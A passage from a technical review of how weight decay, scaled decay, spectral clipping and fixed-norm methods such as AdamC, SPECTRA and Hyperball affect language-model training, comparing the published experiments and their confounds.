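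The edge disappeared with small batches and after a large enough drop in the learning rate η. After smaller drops, it sometimes came back as training continued. Late shrinkage of the norm happens while η falls. Under constant decay, the equilibrium norm falls like √η, so the effective learning rate η/‖W‖ also falls like √η. Training therefore still moves away from the threshold, but more slowly than it would if the norm stayed constant. At the common λ of 0.1, which Cai and colleagues used in most runs, the shrinking norm is thus unlikely to cause instability late in training, though they did not vary λ to isolate its effect.

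### Why gradients grow late in training

Another sign of shrinking weights is a rise in the gradient norm near the end of long runs. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traces it to weight decay. For a scale-invariant matrix under gradient descent without momentum, growth and decay balance when η²‖g‖² = 2ηλ‖W‖², which gives

‖g‖/‖W‖ = √(2λ/η)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the ratio is about 0.045. Cutting η to a quarter doubles the ratio. Defazio first checked the formula on a ResNet-50 with a constant learning rate. The normalised layers started with different ratios, but all soon converged to the predicted value and stayed there.

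With a cosine schedule, which lowers η smoothly towards zero, the measured ratios quickly approached the predicted value and followed it closely for most of the run. At the end they rose steeply but lagged behind the prediction, because equilibrium takes longer to reach when η is small.

For AdamW, Defazio's derivation is rougher. It leaves out momentum, replaces one norm with an upper bound, and gives √(η/2λ) as the ℓ∞ norm of each layer. Under the noise model, √(η/2λ) is instead the RMS of the entries, and the largest of a million entries is about five times as large. So the formula is safer as an estimate of the typical entry than of the largest one.

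Defazio's remedy is to lower the decay along with the learning rate, using

λ̂ = λη/η_max

where η_max is the peak learning rate. Since the training step multiplies λ̂ by η again, the weights shrink by the fraction λη²/η_max per step. The equilibrium ratio becomes √(2λ/η_max), which no longer depends on the schedule. AdamC applies this rule to every linear layer except the output layer, and ordinary AdamW decay to the rest.

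Suppose η peaks at 0.001 and ends at 0.0001, with λ = 0.1. Ordinary decay shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step at the peak and 0.001% at the end. AdamC also shrinks them by 0.01% at the peak, but by only 0.0001% at the end. The equilibrium RMS falls from 0.071 to 0.022 with ordinary decay but stays at 0.071 with AdamC.

Defazio tested AdamC on a 120-million-parameter language model with the Llama 3 design, trained on 200 billion tokens. With AdamW, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training, and the weight norm fell quickly. With AdamC, most of the rise in the gradient norm disappeared, the weight norm was far more stable, and the loss was lower. Runs of 10 billion tokens, a common length for comparing optimisers, were too short to show the problem. Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser but kept λ at 0.05, so a smaller constant λ might have reduced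 the difference between them.

The larger gradient is a sign that the weights have shrunk. It isn't a problem in itself for AdamW, which cancels it by dividing by the recent gradient size. Any harm would come through the effective learning rate.

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* questions Defazio's reasoning, which relies on the gradient being perpendicular to the weights. In a vision transformer test, it removed the norm growth caused by the perpendicular part of each AdamW update. The weight norm and the accuracy (77.15% against 77.45%) hardly changed. The paper takes this as evidence that perpendicular steps contribute little to the norm. The noise model also predicts this once momentum is included. With momentum of 0.9, the squared length of the steps supplies only about a nineteenth of the growth, and the overlap between successive steps supplies the rest.

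The paper derives the same rule differently. It assumes only that updates eventually become independent of the weights, which gives a squared equilibrium norm proportional to η/λ for any optimiser with decoupled decay. Keeping the norm constant then requires λ proportional to η. Applying this rule to Scion made the weight and gradient norms more stable and produced a better model.

### Scaled decay with Muon

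The same rule has had its largest published test with Muon. Apte calls the combination Muon-SW, and writes its step as

W ← (1 − λη²/η_max)W − η′O

where O is Muon's update and η′ is the learning rate with the Moonshot scaling. The models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks (here two of eight). The active parameters are the ones a single token uses. Apte trained four sizes on 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter, with λ = 0.1 for both methods and a learning rate that fell to a tenth of its peak.

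| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Best validation loss, constant decay | Best validation loss, scaled decay | Fewer steps to the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73M | 30M | 18B | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 265M | 95M | 58B | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520M | 180M | 117B | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932M | 310M | 197B | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

The largest model reached a loss of 2.675 in 264,000 steps with scaled decay and 374,000 with constant decay, so constant decay needed about 1.4 times as many training tokens. The reduction in steps tends to grow with model size, but the gap in loss does not, at 0.053 for the smallest model and 0.045 for the largest. At a lower loss, each further improvement takes more steps, so the same gap corresponds to a larger reduction in steps.

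The rule had its intended effect on the norms. With constant decay, the RMS of the largest model's weights peaked early and then fell by about 60%, to 0.029. With scaled decay, it became nearly constant and ended at about 0.16. For these settings, the noise model with Muon's momentum of 0.95 gives an equilibrium RMS of at most 0.19, so noise and momentum can explain the plateau without any steady signal in the gradients.

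The effective learning rate is a more likely reason for the gain than Apte's explanation that constant decay targets the wrong weights, which matters little for scale-invariant matrices. Under constant decay, the norm fell by a factor of 2.5 from its early peak to the end of training while η fell by a factor of about 10, so the effective learning rate fell only about fourfold. Under scaled decay it fell about tenfold, and by the end it was more than five times lower than under constant decay. The lower effective learning rate leaves less noise in the weights at the end of training.

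Apte did not tune the baseline for this, and all runs used a single value of λ. The peak learning rates came from short AdamW runs and a rule for adjusting them to longer training. The largest model's peak was 0.0048, far above the 0.0002 that Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used with the same λ, so weight decay removed a larger share of the weights at each step. In those two models, the norm would follow the learning rate more slowly, and scaled decay might help less.

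### The same rule in a frontier-scale model

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used decay of this kind in Inkling, a much larger model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The lab used Muon for the large matrices and Adam for the rest, and tied weight decay to the square of the learning rate. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Defazio identified this method as his own correction. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical reviews of language models, reports that the lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, which is about 1,100 per active parameter.

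According to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the lab found that the rule helped keep the size of the weights stable across training runs of different lengths. The noise model explains why. If each step removes a fraction cη² of the weights, for some constant c, then growth and decay both scale with η². For updates that are independent from step to step, with entries of RMS s before multiplication by η, the equilibrium RMS is s/√(2c), which doesn't depend on the schedule or the peak learning rate. Under constant λ, the norm depends on how long the run spends at each learning rate. The finding doesn't show whether the rule lowered Inkling's loss.

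### Whether a shrinking norm helps or harms

A smaller weight norm raises the effective learning rate, which is an argument both for weight decay and against letting the norm shrink. D'Angelo et al. and Glentis et al. attribute the lower loss of runs with weight decay to this effect. Defazio and Apte report better results when the effect weakens towards the end of training. The table shows how a scale-invariant matrix changes when the learning rate η falls tenfold, assuming the weights have time to reach equilibrium.

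| | Constant λ | λ scaled with η |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium norm | Falls 3.2-fold | Stays the same |
| Effective learning rate | Falls 3.2-fold | Falls tenfold |
| Gradient norm | Rises 3.2-fold | Stays the same |

Turning the weight vector faster helps early in training but adds noise at the end. Scaled decay applies the full decay at the peak learning rate and reduces it later, so it keeps much of the early benefit. This fits the experiment in which Liu and colleagues let the norm grow faster late in training and got a lower loss. Fixing the norm also makes the effective learning rate fall in proportion to the learning rate η.

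If scaled decay helps only by changing the effective learning rate, a steeper learning-rate schedule with constant decay should achieve the same result. Liu and colleagues' matching experiments, which included Muon, suggest it would. Testing this on Apte's models would require a constant-decay baseline whose learning rate falls well below a tenth of its peak. Without that baseline, the 29% saving compares scaled decay with only one schedule. That schedule is relevant, since Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and kept λ at 0.1.

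## Experiments that cap singular values

Weight decay shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same fraction, while a spectral cap lowers only those above a threshold. Some methods apply the cap to the optimiser's update, and others to the weights.

### Why updates can have large singular values

Jiang and colleagues recorded the singular values of gradients in a 124-million-parameter model at four points in training. In each matrix they examined, a few singular values were orders of magnitude larger than the rest, mainly because of sampling noise. To isolate the noise, they estimated the true gradient from 4,096 samples and subtracted this estimate from the gradients of single samples. The largest singular values of the difference often exceeded the spectral norm of the true gradient, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to its main ones.

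AdamW and Signum do not reliably remove these spikes, because they rescale each entry separately. The spectral norm of a Signum update depends on the pattern of signs. For a 768-by-768 matrix, it is about 55 if the signs are random, and reaches its maximum of 768 if every row repeats the same pattern or its exact opposite. Jiang and colleagues measured spectral norms between 70 and 1,300 for Signum updates, some of them to larger matrices. AdamW's updates were more even than the raw gradients but had no fixed ceiling. At η = 0.0005, an update with a spectral norm of 1,300 can add 0.65 to the spectral norm of the weights in one step.

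### Clipping the update

SPECTRA, the method that Jiang and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2026, works with any optimiser that uses decoupled weight decay. The optimiser computes its update U as usual. SPECTRA then lowers every singular value of U above a threshold c to c, keeps the directions, and takes the step

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − αη clip(U)

The factor α is 1 unless the matrix has more rows than columns, in which case it is the square root of their ratio. The weight decay term does not change.

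Suppose an update has singular values of 100, 8 and 2, and the threshold c is 10. Spectral clipping turns them into 10, 8 and 2. Ordinary gradient clipping, which scales the whole matrix down until its Frobenius norm is 10, would give about 10, 0.8 and 0.2, so the largest value would still dominate. Clipping individual entries at 10 would leave a Signum update unchanged, since its entries are all 1 or −1.

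Finding singular values exactly at every step would be too slow, so SPECTRA replaces each singular value σ with σ/√(1 + σ²/c²), which takes about ten rounds of matrix multiplication. With c = 10, this smoother rule turns 100, 8 and 2 into 9.95, 6.2 and 1.96. SPECTRA made each training step 17–19% slower in a 160-million-parameter model but only about 2% slower in a 780-million-parameter model, because the rest of the computation takes much longer there. During learning-rate warmup, SPECTRA raises c so that the largest possible weight update stays the same size.

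### The optimisation problem behind it

If U is simply the momentum, clipping has an exact interpretation. The step is then a Frank–Wolfe step, the kind of move that links weight decay to a hidden limit, for the problem of minimising

loss(W) + (λ/2α)‖W‖²

over all matrices with a spectral norm of at most αc/λ. Without the penalty, Frank–Wolfe would aim for a point V whose singular values are all at the limit, as Muon does. The penalty makes large singular values costly. A momentum singular value σ is worth following only up to ασ/λ, or up to αc/λ if σ is above c. Moving a fraction ηλ of the way there gives a step of αη times the smaller of σ and c, which is the clipped update.

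With α = 1, the penalty is the same ℓ2 penalty that decay already adds under plain gradient descent, so clipping adds only the limit. Jiang and colleagues recommend c of about 10 and λ of about 0.1, which puts the limit at 100 and the penalty at 0.05‖W‖². That limit is loose compared with the ceiling of 10 for unscaled Muon, or with the spectral norm of about 4.5 that pure noise under AdamW would give a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. It is much tighter than the guaranteed ceiling of 7,680 for a 768-by-768 matrix under unclipped Signum.

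One experiment tested the theory on a classifier with a 10-by-10 weight matrix and 80 noisy training examples. Clipped momentum converged to the minimum of the penalised problem, larger penalties gave smaller Frobenius norms, and a suitable penalty lowered the loss on new data. The exact result does not cover the language-model experiments, because they clip the updates of AdamW and Signum rather than plain momentum.

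For Signum, they draw an approximate link to a penalty of b/2 times the square of the largest absolute entry. If that largest entry is fixed at r, the Frank–Wolfe target is again a corner of the box, where every entry is r or −r. The best r is the sum of the absolute gradient entries divided by b. The target is therefore a multiple of the gradient's sign matrix, and clipping its singular values brings it within the spectral limit.

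This argument has two gaps. First, the clipped target is generally not the best point within the limit. Second, the size of the target varies with the gradient, but the size of Signum's steps does not, so b would have to change at every step to match. Signum with decay also already limits every entry to 1/λ, and the argument does not prove that clipping makes the largest entries smaller in practice.

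### What happened to the norms

To check this, Jiang and colleagues tracked the weights of an 820-million-parameter model with 12 wide layers over 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each. They trained it with AdamW, Signum and AdEMAMix (AdamW with a second, much slower average of past gradients), each with and without clipping. They summed the ℓ∞ norms of all the weight matrices and, separately, the Frobenius norms. Clipping lowered the ℓ∞ total for all three optimisers. They say this confirms the ℓ∞ penalty, but make no matching claim about the Frobenius curves. Their broader statement that SPECTRA gives smaller weight norms is therefore based on the ℓ∞ norms, which measure only the largest entry in each matrix.

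Clipping could lower the norm by shortening the steps, without acting as a penalty. For pure noise, AdamW's update to this model's 2,048 × 2,048 attention output matrix has singular values of up to about 21, and the smooth clipping rule with c = 10 shortens the whole update by about 40%. Under the noise model, the equilibrium norm falls by the same 40%, while the angle the matrix turns per step stays the same. The AdamW runs with and without clipping had the same learning rate, warmup and λ, so shorter steps may be the main reason their norms differed.

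The Signum runs also differ in weight decay, which was five times as strong per step in the clipped run. Decay per step is ηλ, and λ was 0.1 in both runs, but the learning rate η was 0.001 with clipping and 0.0002 without. The higher learning rate roughly offset the smaller clipped updates, so the entries moved by similar amounts per step in both runs. With c = 10, the entries of the clipped update for this matrix have an RMS of at most 0.22, compared with exactly 1 without clipping. Raising λ to 0.5 in the unclipped run would have matched the decay, but Jiang and colleagues report no such run.

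### Loss and accuracy

The most informative comparison uses a 780-million-parameter model with 32 narrower layers. Jiang and colleagues gave the unclipped optimisers extra training steps to compensate for the time clipping takes. Mars is a variant of AdamW that uses the previous gradient to reduce noise.

| Optimiser | Validation loss, 16,000 steps | With 20% more steps | With clipping, 16,000 steps |
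|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.608 | 2.590 | 2.582 |
| Signum | 2.600 | 2.580 | 2.573 |
| AdEMAMix | 2.591 | 2.571 | 2.574 |
| Mars | 2.598 | 2.579 | 2.573 |
| Muon with Moonshot scaling | 2.595 | 2.574 | Not tested |

Clipping reduced AdamW's loss by more than training for 20% more steps (and so on 20% more tokens) did. For AdEMAMix, clipping reduced the loss by slightly less than the extra training did. The clipped versions did not benefit from more careful tuning, since plain AdamW used the best of three learning rates at this size and clipped AdamW was run with only one.

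The choice of λ is a more serious problem. These runs had about 21 training tokens per parameter, and Han and colleagues found that AdamW does best with λ between 0.5 and 1.0 in runs of about that length. With λ fixed at 0.1, the unclipped baselines may have had too little decay, and a better-tuned λ might have narrowed the gap.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the 820-million-parameter models on ten question-answering and language tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt.

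| Optimiser | Average accuracy without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.76% | 50.30% |
| Signum | 49.84% | 51.62% |
| AdEMAMix | 49.05% | 50.99% |

With clipping, Signum improved on all ten tasks and AdamW on seven. AdamW's gain of about half a point is small for a comparison between two trained models. More than half of AdEMAMix's gain came from a single set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.9%. Muon with Moonshot scaling scored 50.59% without clipping, which is higher than clipped AdamW's score.

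### Which part of the clipping matters

Jiang and colleagues varied c in a 160-million-parameter model trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Threshold c | No clipping | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.958 | 2.975 | 2.940 | 2.936 | 2.936 | 2.940 |

The loss barely changes between c = 5 and c = 50, although the spectral limit on the weights rises tenfold, from 50 to 500. In a square matrix of this model's width, a pure-noise update has singular values of at most about 18, so a threshold of 50 leaves nearly all of it intact. Clipping at 50 still gives more than four fifths of the best improvement. This suggests that most of the gain comes from removing rare, very large singular values rather than from the limit on the weights or a general shrinking of the norm. The poor result at c = 1 is less informative, because clipping that hard shortens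 nearly every step and the learning rate stayed the same.

Setting all singular values of AdamW's update to one, as Muon does with its momentum, worked less well. With the same model and learning-rate schedule, the best loss was 2.973, worse than plain AdamW's 2.958. The relative sizes of the smaller singular values in AdamW's updates seem to carry useful information.

Clipping also lets Signum train at higher learning rates. With small batches of 16,000 tokens, plain Signum became unstable as the learning rate rose, while clipped Signum stayed stable and improved validation perplexity by 2.5 over the best plain run. The difference was larger in a test with batches of eight short texts. Plain Signum reached a loss of 3.688 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 4.955 at 0.0002, while clipped Signum reached 3.439 at 0.001. Clipping the raw gradient as well lowered the loss to 3.425. Part of this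 tolerance for higher learning rates arises because a clipped step is much shorter than an unclipped one at the same learning rate.

The benefit was smaller in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used µP, a set of rules for choosing starting weights and learning rates so that the same settings work at any width. Over a short run of 8 billion tokens, clipping lowered AdEMAMix's best loss from 2.642 to 2.635. In a smaller µP model, Jiang and colleagues found that gradient spikes were less pronounced and noise spikes mostly appeared near the end of training. This would help explain the smaller benefit if clipping works by removing spikes, though the shorter run may also have contributed.

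Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, continued training small public models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They split the directions of Muon's momentum into a few leading ones and the rest, gave the rest more weight, and rescaled the update to its original Frobenius norm, so that only its shape changed. This mainly shrank the leading directions. In 30 settings, it lowered the final loss by an average of 0.07% to 0.15% of the starting loss, compared with standard Muon. For a starting loss of 3, that is only 0.002 to 0.004. Muon already flattens the singular values, so there is less to gain than with AdamW, but changing the shape alone did help a little. (The SPECTRA method in their comparisons is not the one by Jiang and colleagues.) *MuCon* (2026) proposes replacing Muon's equal singular values with clipped ones and focuses on how to compute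 them.

The SPECTRA experiments keep weight decay and change the updates, so they do not show whether the smaller weight norms cause the gains. A direct test would rescale the weights in an unclipped run to the norms of the clipped run and adjust the learning rate to match, as Liu and colleagues did for other optimisers.

### Capping the weights themselves

A function is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most K times as much. For a matrix, the smallest such K is its spectral norm. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to train whole transformers with a known K by keeping the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit σ_max after every step. They define the norm so that a matrix with norm 1 never increases the RMS of a vector.

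They compared seven ways of holding the weights down. Three of them worked best with Muon:

- **Spectral normalisation** divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks the small ones.
- **Spectral hard cap** lowers only the singular values above the limit, using an approximation whose errors can build up late in training.
- **Spectral soft cap** applies two polynomials, first x − ax³ and then x + ax³, to every singular value x. With a = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7% and one of 0.1 by only 0.0003%.

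The soft cap uses the smallest *a* that offsets the largest increase in the norm that a Muon step can cause, so the norm provably never exceeds the limit. The proof needs an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so it does not cover AdamW. The "spectral hammer", designed for AdamW, resets only the largest singular value at each step. It performed well but does not guarantee that the norm stays within the limit, because several singular values can grow at once.

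Across 2,400 small training runs on images and on Shakespeare's text, Muon reached a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers had the same accuracy, about 45%, but their bounds were 15.2 and about 7,600. The one with the lower bound lost less accuracy on images altered to fool it.

A normal transformer has no finite Lipschitz bound, so they also had to change the architecture. They removed the normalisation layers, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the layer's input and output, and rescaled attention. A 2-million-parameter model of this kind, with a bound below 2, reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next character of Shakespeare's text. They then trained 145-million-parameter models on web text and compared their accuracy, the share of tokens predicted correctly, with that of a highly tuned public baseline that also uses Muon.

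| Limit σ_max and method | Certified Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Validation loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, normalisation | 10 | 0.7B | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7B | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7B | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| 8, normalisation | 10^134 | 0.7B | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| 16, normalisation | 10^264 | 2.8B | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
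| No limit, same architecture | None | 0.7B | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| Tuned baseline | None | 0.7B | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |

A bound of 10 cuts accuracy by nearly half, and a bound of 10^264 is too large to be a useful guarantee. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so the total grows very quickly once individual matrices may amplify their input. These bounds describe the worst case, and the small activations suggest that the trained model stays far from it.

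The capped model needed four times as many tokens to match the baseline, so the cap did not speed up training. It did keep training stable in place of normalisation, since the same architecture diverged without the cap. Without normalisation layers, the size of a matrix matters directly, so the cap serves a different purpose from norm control in an ordinary language model.

### Holding the spectral norm fixed

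In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep the normalisation layers and hold the spectral norm of every hidden matrix fixed throughout training, at a value proportional to the square root of the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. An input with an RMS of 1 then produces an output whose RMS is at most a constant, whatever the width of the model. In their tests, a constant of 2 worked best.

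At each step, the optimiser finds the largest singular value of the weight matrix and rescales the matrix to the target norm. It then looks for an update that leaves this norm unchanged. A plain Muon step may push partly along the matrix's top singular direction, and the next rescaling would undo that part. To avoid this, the method adds a multiple of that direction to the momentum before setting the momentum's singular values to one, and searches for the multiple at which the update no longer changes the norm. This condition is exact only for very small steps, so small errors remain, and the rescaling removes them. The hidden matrices have no weight decay.

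Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They also tested a simpler variant, MuonSphere, which rescales the weights and then takes an ordinary Muon step.

| Optimiser | Fewer steps than AdamW to the same loss | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Time per step, compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0% | 54.75% | −2% |
| Muon | 12% | 55.26% | 0% |
| MuonSphere | Not given | 56.19% | +1% |
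| Spectral sphere | 19% | 56.35% | +11% |

The full method needs about 8% fewer steps than Muon, but each step takes 11% longer, so it saves no time at this size. MuonSphere achieves about 85% of the full method's accuracy gain over Muon and takes 1% more time than Muon, and Xie and colleagues recommend it when compute is the main constraint. These runs used the best learning rate for AdamW, which was half the rate that suited Muon and the spectral sphere, so the comparison probably understates their advantage over AdamW.

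The spectral sphere also had the lowest and steadiest loss in a 200-layer model, where AdamW's loss spiked often. In a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, it spread tokens more evenly among the experts than AdamW or Muon did. Its best learning rate stayed the same from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, whereas Muon's changed.

MuonSphere differs from Muon mainly in replacing decay with a fixed spectral norm, which makes it a closer test of the norm's role than SPECTRA. But the change also alters the effective learning rate, which falls further by the end of training when the norm stays constant, as it did in Apte's runs with scaled decay. Xie and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Muon and a learning-rate schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, so the accuracy gain may come from a lower effective learning rate late in training.

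### Whether decay is still needed under a cap

Muon++, the method in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026), keeps the spectral norm constant with less computation. It removes the strongest direction of the weights from the momentum before computing the update. The largest singular value then stays constant as long as no other exceeds it. If the two largest are 1 and 0.2, a single step can safely add up to 0.8 to the smaller one. In very wide matrices the two largest are almost equal, so Zhao adds explicit rescaling for those, but considers it unnecessary up to a width of about 4,096. The strongest direction also stays fixed while the condition holds.

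Zhao argues that weight decay may still matter under such a constraint. A constrained optimiser can stop at any point that satisfies the constraint and has zero gradient, while decay keeps pulling the weights away from it. Zhao does not develop the point further, and the algorithm does not use decay.

Whether the argument applies depends on how a method enforces its limit. If the optimiser rescales the whole matrix to a fixed norm at every step, the rescaling cancels the decay. With η = 0.005 and λ = 0.1, for example, decay shrinks the weights by 0.05% before each update. The next rescaling reverses this, and the only lasting effect is that the update is 0.05% larger relative to the weights, as if the learning rate had been 0.05% higher. Under a cap such as the soft cap, most singular values are below the limit and can still grow, so decay can still limit their growth.

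In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues dropped decay from the hidden matrices because they considered it redundant, but they write in an appendix that exact rescaling is usually combined with ordinary decay. They also describe there a softer version of rescaling that replaces decay. It shrinks the matrix by a fraction ηλ when its spectral norm is above the target and enlarges it by the same fraction when the norm is below. They kept decay on the embeddings, although turning it off there seemed to work slightly better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

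## Experiments that fix the norm and drop weight decay

Most experiments that replace weight decay with a fixed norm fix the Frobenius norm of whole matrices, or the lengths of their rows or columns, because these need only sums of squared entries. Finding the largest singular value of every matrix at every step takes more computation.

Weight normalisation, which Tim Salimans and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2016, splits the incoming weights of each unit (one row of a matrix) into a trainable length and a direction. It doesn't fix any norm, because the vector that stores the direction can still grow, so its effective learning rate still drifts. nGPT, a transformer design that Loshchilov and three colleagues published in 2024, keeps the rows of some matrices and the columns of others at length 1 and uses no weight decay. It also normalises the activations and replaces each residual sum with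 an interpolation between a layer's input and output, so its results do not isolate the effect of fixing the norm. Most later methods apply the constraint in the optimiser and leave the architecture unchanged, which makes the comparison with weight decay cleaner.

### One Hyperball step

Wen and colleagues first described Hyperball in a 2025 blog post and published the full paper in June 2026. The method keeps the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix at its starting value R, and it works with any base optimiser. The Adam version is AdamH and the Muon version is MuonH. Each step goes as follows:

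1. The base optimiser computes its update U as usual, and Hyperball rescales U to norm R.
2. The weights move by η times the rescaled update, a step of length ηR.
3. Hyperball rescales the weights to norm R.

In one formula,

W ← R · (W − ηV) / ‖W − ηV‖, with V = R · U / ‖U‖

Suppose a matrix has only two entries, 3 and 4, so its norm R is 5. The optimiser's update is U = (8, −6), which has norm 10, and η is 0.1. Rescaling U to norm R gives V = (4, −3). Subtracting ηV from the weights gives (2.6, 4.3), which has norm 5.025, and rescaling to norm 5 gives (2.587, 4.279). The weights have turned by about 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), which matches η. An update ten times as long would have the same effect, because U is rescaled before the step.

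In real runs η is closer to 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees per step. An, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 330-million-parameter model on a sphere of this kind at a constant η of 0.01 in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*. The measured angle stayed constant, as the geometry predicts. Under weight decay, the angle reaches a steady value only after thousands of steps.

The final rescaling is a form of weight decay. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* writes it as a factor, 0.995 in the example, that multiplies both the old weights and the update. For a step at right angles to the weights, the factor is about 1 − η²/2, so fixing the norm removes a fraction of about η²/2 of the weights per step. Apte and Thinking Machines Lab built the same dependence on η² into their decay schedules. When momentum gives the steps an outward component, Hyperball shrinks the weights more.

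Wen and colleagues apply Hyperball to the attention and feed-forward matrices and train the embeddings and normalisation gains with ordinary Adam. Fixing R doesn't necessarily limit what the model can compute, because the trainable gains can compensate. An and colleagues found that models with a larger R did learn smaller gains.

### Speed against weight decay

Wen and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on one to eight Chinchilla budgets, or about 24 to 190 billion tokens. They fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses to estimate how many more tokens AdamW would need to match each method. This token-equivalent speedup was about 10% for MuonW and 20–30% for MuonH, and MuonH's grew with the length of training. MuonH typically started slightly behind and overtook as the learning rate fell, much as runs with weight decay do against runs without it.

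The paper's introduction describes the 20–30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the paper measured it against AdamW's curve. If AdamW needs 1.1 times as many tokens to match MuonW and 1.2 to 1.3 times as many to match MuonH, then MuonW would need roughly 9–18% more tokens to match MuonH. This smaller range is the better estimate of the fixed norm's contribution.

MuonH and MuonW were each used to train a 130-million-parameter model on budgets from 1 to 128 billion tokens, with a search for the best learning rate at each budget. MuonH had the lower loss at every budget. Curves fitted to these losses level off at 3.065 for MuonH and 3.079 for MuonW. These limits are extrapolations, but the largest budget, at almost 1,000 tokens per parameter, is far along the curve.

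At 8 billion parameters, after 159 billion tokens, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. This result is the weakest evidence about the norm, because Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand and MuonH also replaces Adam with Muon.

The benchmark results are easier to check because they come from a public leaderboard, the third track of modded-nanogpt, which fixes the model and data and counts training steps. NorMuon is a variant of Muon.

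| Base optimiser | Steps with weight decay | Loss | Steps with Hyperball | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 3.2790 | 4,875 | 3.2741 |
| Muon (tuned) | 3,325 | 3.2790 | 3,325 | 3.2782 |
| NorMuon | 3,250 | 3.2789 | 3,250 | 3.2778 |

With Hyperball, Adam needed 13% fewer steps and reached a lower loss. Hyperball saved no steps over the tuned Muon baseline, and the losses differed by less than 0.001, so the gain over a well-tuned baseline can be close to zero. This doesn't contradict the larger experiments by Wen and colleagues, because these runs are short and Wen and colleagues found that MuonH's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters grew with training length.

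### Comparisons with a tuned baseline

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, tuned the baseline more thoroughly. They trained a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion tokens, using Muon at 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and MuonH at a range of learning rates. The best losses were 2.479 for Muon and 2.475 for MuonH. Setting weight decay to four times its best value raised Muon's loss to 2.500, a larger change than the gap between the two optimisers. In this test, the main benefit of fixing the norm was not having to tune weight decay.

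An and colleagues trained Qwen3-style models of three sizes on 40 tokens per parameter, with five random seeds each. The table shows their validation perplexities converted to losses, along with the results of the other two groups.

| Run | Muon with decay | MuonH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 130M, fitted limit | 3.079 | 3.065 | 0.014 |
| Ren and colleagues, 208M | 2.479 | 2.475 | 0.004 |
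| An and colleagues, 240M | 3.031 | 3.023 | 0.008 |
| An and colleagues, 600M | 2.732 | 2.723 | 0.009 |
| An and colleagues, 1.2B | 2.564 | 2.559 | 0.005 |

MuonH does best in every row, by a small margin. In the 780-million-parameter runs of Jiang and colleagues, 20% more training lowered Muon's loss by 0.021. At that rate, differences of 0.004 to 0.009 are equivalent to training on about 4–9% more tokens, and somewhat more in longer runs, where the loss falls more slowly. In An and colleagues' runs, the perplexity varied between seeds by about a tenth of the gap, so the small advantage is real.

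Ren and colleagues searched over the weight decay λ, while Wen and colleagues describe a search over only the learning rate η for the 130-million-parameter runs. Leaving λ untuned handicaps the baseline less in long runs. Once the norm has settled, the loss depends mainly on the product ηλ, as Li, Wen and colleagues found, and a search over η at fixed λ also varies that product. In short runs the norm has not yet reached equilibrium, so λ needs its own search.

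### The schedule that a fixed norm implies

If a fixed norm helps only by changing how fast the weights turn, then ordinary Muon with the right learning-rate schedule should do equally well. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, worked out the conversion. A Muon step with learning rate η, update U and decay λ turns a scale-invariant matrix exactly as far as a MuonH step with learning rate

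η‖U‖ / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖)

where ‖W‖ is the norm of Muon's weights. For example, if η is 0.02, the update has norm 28 and the weights have norm 50, the matching MuonH rate is about 0.011. MuonH also has to rescale the gradients that go into its momentum. Muon's gradients shrink as its weights grow, so older gradients weigh more in Muon's running average than they would at a constant norm.

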